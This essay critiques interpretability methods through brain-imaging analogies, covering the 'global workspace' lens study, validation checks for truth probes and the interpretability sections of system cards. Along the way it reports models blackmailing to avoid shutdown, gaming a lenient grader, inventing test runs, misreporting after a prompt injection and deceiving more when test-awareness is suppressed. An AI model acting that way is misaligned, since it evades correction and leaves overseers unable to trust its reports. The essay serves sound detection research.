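P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

The denominator is how often the region is active for any reason. If many tasks activate the region, the denominator is large and the activity is weak evidence of which task the person was doing.

Poldrack used a database of published comparisons between tasks to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a frontal lobe region known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5 per cent). If a researcher thinks before the scan that a task has a 50 per cent chance of involving language, seeing activity in Broca's area should raise this to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085), or about 69 per cent. If the researcher instead starts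 from 27 per cent, the share of language comparisons in the database, the probability rises only to 45 per cent, so the task is still more likely not to involve language.

A 2003 study of social rejection compared rejection to physical pain because both engage the anterior cingulate, although an earlier study had also found that region active during a memory task.

Researchers who name a feature after a concept risk the same mistake. Suppose a feature is active on 90 per cent of deceptive passages and 5 per cent of others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95 per cent of the passages that activate it are deceptive, and "deception" seems a fair name. But if only 1 in 100 passages in ordinary use is deceptive, the feature will be active on 90 deceptive passages and 495 others out of every 10,000. Only about 15 per cent of the passages that activate it are then deceptive.

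Reverse inference is easier to fix in a neural network than in brain imaging. Poldrack had to estimate how often a brain region is active from published studies, which are not a representative sample of mental activity. An interpretability researcher can run the network on a million ordinary passages and count how often a feature is active. The harder part is deciding which passages contain the concept, especially if the concept is something like deception.

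### A "global workspace" in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involves nearly all of these problems. The study applies global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious and takes place in specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues report something similar in Claude but take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

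Their main tool is the *Jacobian lens*. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, it calculates a direction at each layer. Pushing the activations slightly along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 text prompts, to output the word, either at once or later. The researchers can then see which words an activation makes more likely, even if the model never outputs them. They call the part of the activations made up of a few of these directions the *J-space*.

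For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the new correct answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

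The study uses a good range of controls:

| Other explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any push of the same size would change what the model reports | push along the rest of the concept's representation | the new item entered the model's top five answers in 5% of trials, against 59% for the J-space part |
| The "spider" direction already contains the answer "8" | swap the answers directly and compare where each swap works | swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers |
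| Removing any attention heads would disrupt the model | remove the same number of random heads from the same layers | reports of an artificially inserted thought fell from 54% to 9%, but did not fall in the control |
| The lens shows suspicious words in any model | use a model trained without the hidden goal | "reward" and "bias" never appeared in it |

The first control is the most convincing, because the J-space part accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation. The lens is less open to some of the earlier criticisms. It isn't trained on labels, so it can't memorise them as a probe can. It also gives no weight to a direction that later computation doesn't use, which rules out the simplest form of the patching illusion. The spider result couldn't come from a network with random weights, because such a network would have no correct answer to redirect.

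Other results are weaker. In one experiment, Claude read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a possible test. When the researchers removed the directions for a list of such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180. But they had picked the words from the lens output on the same six prompts they used to measure blackmail, so the 7 per cent rate might be quite different on other prompts. This is a much milder problem than choosing voxels for their correlations, because they chose the words for their meaning and not for their effect on blackmail.

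The study also contains a reverse inference, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is speculative. They told the model to copy a sentence while *not* thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared on the lens anyway, and so did the word "damn", in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the model before its training as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when the instruction was to think about the bridge. One interpretation is that the model noticed its failure. But it failed in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes for comparison, so "damn" may be a response to the instruction alone.

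Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens can only name concepts that fit in a single vocabulary item, and that some of its output makes no sense to them. They haven't measured how often that happens. Swapping one concept for another across a range of questions, such as a country's capital and its language, worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

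### What outside researchers made of it

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had received a draft in advance, and his group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. They needed only 25 prompts to build the lens, and they checked the results faster than a brain-imaging laboratory could check a rival's.

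He considers the core claims replicated, with mixed results in the details. Experiments on what the model reports showed a weak effect in the right direction, and tests in several languages worked. The experiments on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed, perhaps because his group made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step. He suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that the model may represent in closely related ways. So this test did not rule out the explanation that the table's second control is meant to exclude.

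The evidence convinces Nanda that models have a space where they keep intermediate results and that the lens finds it. It partly convinces him that the lens is useful in practice. He does not feel qualified to judge whether the space is like a global workspace.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, welcomed the work as a landmark but listed differences between the model and the brain. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and they said in their first draft that the study had not shown this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by mixing the representations of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers followed the mixture smoothly, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Another group, led by Patrick Butlin of the research organisation Eleos AI, noted that in the theory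 the workspace broadcasts to separate specialised modules, which nobody has shown in a language model. They also said the evidence that certain attention heads serve the J-space was inconclusive.

The name "global workspace" therefore implies more than most of the experiments show. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, whatever the place where it happens is called. The analogy with the brain rests on several resemblances, some closer than others. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), puts the least certain of the four claims in its title.

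### How much of the field do the failures touch?

Critics can overreach too, as Eklund and colleagues did when they questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that reports of dead-salmon artefacts "abound" and gives what it calls a non-exhaustive list of examples from several families of methods. Even a longer list would not show what share of published work is wrong, because it would not include the total number of studies checked.

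Some of the paper's summaries also overstate the studies they describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that, because of the hydra effect, removing important components will "fail to change behavior". But McGrath and colleagues found that the network restored only about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removal still had an effect. The paper also says that Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, explain random networks, but their proof does not cover studies that allow only linear correspondences between algorithm and network. These are passing remarks in a literature review, and nobody has turned them into headlines, but like the 40,000 figure, they exaggerate the problem.

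Nichols could correct the fMRI figure because Carp had already read 241 papers and recorded how they handled multiple comparisons. To do the same for interpretability, someone would have to take a random sample of papers and count how many claim that a network has learned something, how many of those compare the network with a random one, and how many test the claim on new prompts. Each of the critical studies described above instead tested one or a few methods on a handful of models. Heap and colleagues, for instance, used one family of language models, and Shi and colleagues examined six circuits.

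A survey could be small and still be useful. If 60 of 200 randomly chosen papers lacked a control that their claims needed, the share in the whole literature would probably be between 24 and 37 per cent. The survey would not show how many of the claims were false because, as with the cluster tests, a strong effect can remain when a flawed method is corrected.

Without a count, we can only say which kinds of claim the failures affect. The results on random networks affect a paper that compares a probe's accuracy with guessing, or that reports an autoencoder's interpretability score with nothing to compare it to. They matter much less for a study that changes an activation and reports only how the output changed. Some methods passed these tests, including the basic kind of saliency map and Heap's measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread.

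### The case for the defence

Potts thinks it is wiser to judge interpretability claim by claim than to dismiss the whole area. He also disputes the complaint that interpretability research has never improved anything. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for visualising an image classifier to find a better design, which set a record on a standard test. A copying mechanism, in which a language model looks up what followed a word the last time it appeared, inspired better versions of a different type of language model.

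These cases are good evidence that analysis can be useful, because a higher score on an outside test does not depend on the researcher's interpretation. They are weaker evidence that the interpretations were correct, since a mistaken idea can lead to a good design. Potts also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the field's record look better than it would if only the disputed methods counted.

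He is franker about safety, writing in August 2025 that he had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company changed its training and instructions to fix it. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would put most of his near-term effort into trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

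The workspace study may be an example of such a success. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, without training it to behave differently in the task itself. On a test where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed directions for words linked to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. As in the blackmail experiment, they had picked the words using the same test. Nanda liked the technique but thought that several other theories of how models work could have suggested it, so its success is weak evidence about the workspace.

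A more modest defence does not require one true explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself takes this pragmatic view, and treats an explanation as a model that is good if it helps people predict and control the network. Nanda sees the lens in a similar way: he expects it to miss things and raise many false alarms, and would use it to suggest ideas at the start of an investigation.

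In one of the study's audits, for example, a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and told the user about made-up progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it took them for a *prompt injection*, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda said he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading. An auditor could then test the idea in other ways, such as by making the results look more or less genuine.

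The pragmatic view lowers the standard of proof for a single finding, but it makes the tool's error rate more important. A lens that suggests two bad ideas for every good one saves an auditor time, but at a hundred bad ideas for every good one it may waste more time than it saves. Nanda would like to see more data on how often the lens is wrong. An auditor would also want to know how often someone reading the transcript without the lens would have had the same idea.

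## How can a claim about what a network represents be checked?

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in layer 20 of a 40-layer language model encodes whether a statement is true, and that a probe reads it with 90 per cent accuracy. To find the direction, the researcher wrote sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", made half of them false, and trained probes on every layer. They then tested all the probes on the same 200 sentences and reported the best one.

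The model, the claim and all the results in this table are invented. The checks are in the order a researcher would probably run them.

| Check | Extra cost | Invented result | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the whole search | a few lines of text | 240 combinations tried | none, but it affects how to read the 90% |
| Choose the layer on half the data, score it on the rest | 2,000 new sentences | 87% | a score close to the baselines |
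| Compare with the words alone | minutes | words alone score 64% | words alone score about 87% |
| Compare with random networks | hours | best of 99 scores 70% | five or more of the 99 match the trained network |
| Use statements from other sources | days of writing and labelling | negated 83%, chemistry 78%, arithmetic 54% | chance or worse on everything but the original sentences |
| Push activations along the direction | hours | changes 40% of the model's verdicts; best of 99 random directions changes 9% | random directions do about as well |
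| Ask a second team | weeks | layer 22, 84% | each team's probe fails on the other's sentences |

### Reporting the search

The dead salmon study showed that a search of enough places will usually find an apparent effect by chance. Choosing the best-scoring layer also inflates its measured accuracy. If all 40 layers had a true accuracy of 85 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 90 per cent on the 200 sentences by luck.

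The researcher also tried three token positions and two kinds of probe, so the full search covered 240 combinations. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 92 per cent. The errors would not really be independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but readers can't judge it without knowing how many combinations were tried. The researcher should also publish the scores for all 40 layers, because a peak at layer 20 supports a different claim from similar scores at every layer.

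Brain imaging tried to get this information through reporting standards. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (2008), which came with a checklist, was meant to let other researchers repeat a study from its published description. Yeung's figures imply that about 8 per cent of the 2017 papers that used cluster inference did not state their cluster-defining threshold. We can't tell how much the guidelines helped without a comparable figure from before 2008.

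In *preregistration*, researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, so readers can tell which tests they planned. Seaman (2019), in *Transparency and Reproducibility in the Neuroimaging of Aging*, recommends it because it protects researchers from suspicions of *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives a low p-value. It is reasonable to expect this protection, but Seaman gives no measurement of it.

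*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration for interpretability too, citing the reforms that Poldrack and colleagues proposed for brain imaging in *Scanning the horizon* (2017). Preregistration may do less good in interpretability, because anyone can run a public model and look at the result before registering a plan, whereas a laboratory can't analyse scans it hasn't made yet. Registering a test on sentences that somebody else will write later would be more convincing.

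### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

Researchers who choose a feature or layer because it scores well, then report that same score, will usually overstate how well it performs. To avoid this, our researcher writes 2,000 new sentences, uses 1,000 to train the probes and choose the layer, and scores the chosen probe once on the other 1,000. Layer 20 is chosen again, and its probe scores 87 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

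When sentences are split into training and test halves, all the sentences about one city should go in the same half. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of sentences about cities, then tested it on the same sentences with "not" inserted. It scored 35 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries and the "not" reversed the right answer for every pair. Without the "not", the memorised pairs would have raised the score.

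Vul and colleagues proposed the same remedy for correlations between brain activity and personality. In the one reanalysis they knew of, it reduced the correlation by nearly a third. The score of a probe tested on thousands of sentences will usually fall by much less.

### Beating the words alone

A probe can score well because the sentence gives the answer away. Garg suggests comparing each score with two reference points. The *floor* is the best score a classifier can get from simple inputs, such as the letters and words, with no language model involved. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from everything in the input. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and

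share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the invented example, the words alone score 64 per cent, which is 36 points short of a perfect score. The probe recovers 23 of those 36 points, or 64 per cent. If the words alone had scored 85 per cent, the same probe would have recovered only 2 of 15 points, or 13 per cent.

Garg calculated floors for several well-known probing results. Each row compares a probe with a classifier that used only simple descriptions of the input. The first two rows give R² and the others give accuracy.

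| What the probe predicts | Probe | Simple inputs alone | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of places around the world | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| Locations of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | none |
| Age of a chatbot's user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |

The Othello rows come from a network that learned to predict legal moves in the game. The simple input used for comparison was a record of where each player had placed discs, ignoring the rule that flips captured discs. A linear probe for black and white did worse than this record, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network works out the flips. A probe for "mine" and "theirs" did far better than the record, which is good evidence that the network does work them out.

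Predictions of truth from the words alone scored close to chance on most of the datasets Garg checked, which favours the claim that models represent truth. But they scored 99 and 97 per cent on two sets of sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, probably because a sentence saying that a very large number is larger than another number is nearly always true.

These shares are approximate. Garg assumed a perfect ceiling, which tends to make the share too low, and a better predictor working from the words alone would raise the floor. He also took most of the probe scores from the original papers. But the comparison takes minutes and needs no access to the model, so leaving it out is hard to justify.

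### How many random networks?

Probes can also do well on random networks, which have learned nothing. To claim that each of the 40 layers beats random networks, our researcher would need at least 799 of them under the Bonferroni correction, compared with 239 for BERT's 12 layers. That means training about 32,000 probes, which would take about 18 hours at two seconds each, on top of the time needed to run the networks.

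Because the claim concerns one layer, the researcher can test it with less computation. The researcher runs the whole procedure on each random network, including choosing the best layer on the first half of the sentences, and compares only the final scores. This is a single test, for which 19 random networks are just enough and 99 leave a comfortable margin. The result supports the claim that some layer of this model does better than random networks, but doesn't show that layer 20 is special.

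Eklund and colleagues similarly tested brain-imaging software on null data, using resting scans that other laboratories had shared. Without those scans they could not have run the tests, which exposed an error in software that thousands of researchers were using.

### Statements from another source

Testing a probe on sentences from the template it was trained on can't show whether it detects truth or something that correlates with truth in that template. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used plain statements about cities to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. On plain statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

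In those early layers, the main difference between true and false statements lay along a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Later in the network, a direction that works for both kinds of sentence became the main one. The two were about equally important at layer 12, which an earlier study had examined, so that study probably observed the model partway through the change. A researcher who looks at only one layer could easily mistake a stage in the computation for the final result.

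Truth directions can fail on other kinds of statement too. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes widely failed to transfer between question-answering tasks, and that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for plain statements and the direction for statements in general became more alike as models grew more capable. That suggests the problem with negation may shrink, but it doesn't show that one direction works for every task.

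The best test sentences are ones where a shortcut would fail. Garg compared published probes with his word classifier on such sentences. When both were trained on the number comparisons, the classifier scored 49 per cent on sentences about Spanish translations and the probes scored 97, which is strong evidence that the probes had learned something more general than wording. But a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences scored 7 per cent on "smaller than" sentences in a 13-billion-parameter model, and 55 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had mostly learned the words, and the words that mark a true sentence in one set mark a false sentence in the other.

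A lower score on new data doesn't always count against a probe. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several imaginary studies, a task for which he could calculate the ceiling exactly. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 82 per cent of the headroom, up from 78 per cent, so its score fell because the new data contained less to find. Our researcher can't calculate a ceiling for statements about chemistry, but can ask the model whether they are true. If the model gets only 80 per cent right, a probe score of 78 per cent is close to what we should expect.

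The corresponding reform in brain imaging was to scan more people, which sharply reduced the inflated correlations between brain activity and personality. More sentences about cities would not correct our researcher's claim in the same way, because they would omit the same kinds of cases as the first 2,000.

### Pushing along the direction

The evidence so far shows that the model's activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher asks the model whether each statement is true and pushes the activations along the direction while it answers. In the invented results, this changes 40 per cent of the answers.

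Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so the researcher repeats the test with pushes of the same size along 99 random directions. The strongest of these changes 9 per cent of verdicts, less than the tested direction does, so the p-value is 1/100. Random directions are a lenient control because the model may not use them. A direction that carries other information, such as whether a sentence is about Europe, is a stricter control.

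The kind of change matters as well. A push towards "true" should make the model accept false statements, and a push the other way should make it reject true ones. If both pushes produce both kinds of error, the researcher has probably only disrupted the model.

If changing random directions has as much effect as changing the chosen one, that would refute the claim that the model uses the chosen direction. But if all the effects are small, the claim could still be true, because the rest of the network can compensate for a change in one place. No brain-imaging reform corresponds to this check, which is rarely possible in a living brain.

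### A second team

Analyses of the same network can give different results, so another team should repeat the work with the same question but its own sentences and code. In the invented case, the second team finds its best direction in layer 22 instead of layer 20 and scores 84 per cent. The difference is minor because neighbouring layers often contain similar information. A better test is to try each team's probe on the other team's sentences. If both probes work, the two teams have probably found the same thing, but neither should say that truth is in a particular layer.

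In brain imaging, Nichols wanted researchers to put their full statistical maps in public repositories so that others could check and combine them. *A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research* (Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2016) gives advice on sharing data, code and publications with as little extra work as possible. Seaman describes a standard file format, which lets the same scripts process data from different laboratories, and NeuroVault, a website where researchers post their final results. In *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017), the editors of *Nature Neuroscience* and *Nature Communications* promised to work with researchers on more robust studies.

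These are mostly tools and promises, but shared maps have already let researchers combine the results of 55 of the 70 teams that had disagreed about the same scans.

Interpretability researchers working on a public model can share their data even more easily, because anyone can recreate the activations if the researchers publish the sentences, labels, code and random seeds. For a private model, outsiders depend on the developer to run the tests or give them access.

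### Writing the claim the tests support

These checks show that the original sentence is too broad. A fair version would be: "In the middle layers of this model, one direction separates true from false English statements about cities and chemistry with about 78 to 87 per cent accuracy. Pushing activations along it changes many of the model's true-or-false answers. The direction does not work for arithmetic."

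Even the label "true" may be too strong. Most true statements are also things people often say, so the direction could track familiarity. The researcher could test this with popular mistakes, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A truth direction should mark them false, and a familiarity direction would probably mark them true. The test works only if the model has learned that they are mistakes.

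Eklund and colleagues had to narrow their claim about 40,000 studies after publication. It costs nothing to do it earlier.

### Interpretability evidence in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's report on a new model and its risks. Anthropic's cards from 2026 include evidence from inside its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic experimented with several tools, including sparse autoencoder features and *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

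*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technique whose output may be made up, but counts that output as solid evidence when it mentions a concept consistently at several positions in the text. This consistency rules out a random slip, but not a systematic mistake. Activations at nearby positions share much of their information, so a tool that misreads one may well misread the next, much as false positives in a brain scan form clumps.

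By the summer, Anthropic was using a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the activations at each token into a short description in English. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic took transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, and gave them to another copy of Claude along with the descriptions. That copy looked for places where the activations seemed inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning or contained information the reasoning left out. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

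In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", though the task did not mention a grader. In the final report, the model counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses the same procedure and adds a five-point rating of how much each finding reveals about the model's motives. In one example, the model had no way to run code but claimed that its new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

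The transcripts alone prove the two visible failures, the missing note and the invented test. The descriptions add a possible explanation of why the model failed, but that explanation needs checking. The tool that writes the descriptions is itself a trained language model, so it might infer that no test took place from information about the conversation in the activations, much as a powerful probe can learn an answer the network never computed. One control would be to give the investigator only the transcript and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Another would be to suppress the activations linked to a grader and see whether the model then mentions the overlap.

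In these two white-box sections, Anthropic describes no comparison with random networks, no held-out test and no control directions. Tests of the method itself might belong in the separate paper that the cards cite. Anthropic also doesn't say how many transcripts the investigators searched, or how often they found the same patterns in transcripts that monitoring had *not* flagged. This matters because the search is very large. A transcript of 50,000 tokens could yield 50,000 descriptions, and if one in 10,000 wrongly mentioned a grader, we should expect about five false mentions in that transcript alone.

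Anthropic is careful to state that the activations came from an early version of the model, and that descriptions mentioning "self-preservation" never expressed a first-person wish to survive. It did not treat those descriptions as worrying in themselves. But in the summary of its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further than the evidence when it writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. A narrower claim would be that its tools found representations of wrongdoing when the model took those actions.

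Anthropic also intervened on Claude Opus 4.7 by suppressing activations linked to the idea of being tested. Deception rose slightly more than it had in earlier models, though Anthropic called the effect modest. This kind of evidence is stronger because it measures the model's behavior and does not depend on a description of what the model represents.

### Which checks matter for safety?

In exploratory work, a researcher can stop after recording what they tried, holding back some data and comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the words. These checks take an afternoon and remove many false leads. Comparisons with random networks, interventions and replication by a second team can wait until somebody wants to rely on the result, because until then a wrong idea mostly wastes the researcher's own time.

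If a developer wants to use the direction to catch a model lying, the most important check is testing it on other sources. The probe was trained on simple facts, and a model that misleads its users may do so in very different conditions. If lies are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the feature named "deception". With one lie in every 1,000 statements, a probe that is right 87 per cent of the time would flag about 130 honest ones. The probe might still be useful for choosing which statements to read, but a flag alone couldn't justify accusing the model of lying.

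Intervening on a model matters most when a developer wants to say *why* it did something, because that claim is causal. Developers with an interest in the answer, including any company assessing its own product, have the greatest need for a second team to check the analysis, but outsiders often can't rerun it on a private model.

A developer who relies on interpretability for reassurance also needs to know how often the tool misses a problem. To measure this, another team could train a model with a hidden goal, mix its transcripts with ordinary ones, and count how often the investigators notice. In September, Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns in its new model indicated significant misalignment. It also has evidence from behavioural tests, monitoring and outside evaluations, so the missing controls are less serious than they would be if the judgement depended on the descriptions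 alone. But finding no problem is reassuring only to the extent that the tool can detect one. A missed problem could reach the public, which is worse than investigating a false alarm.
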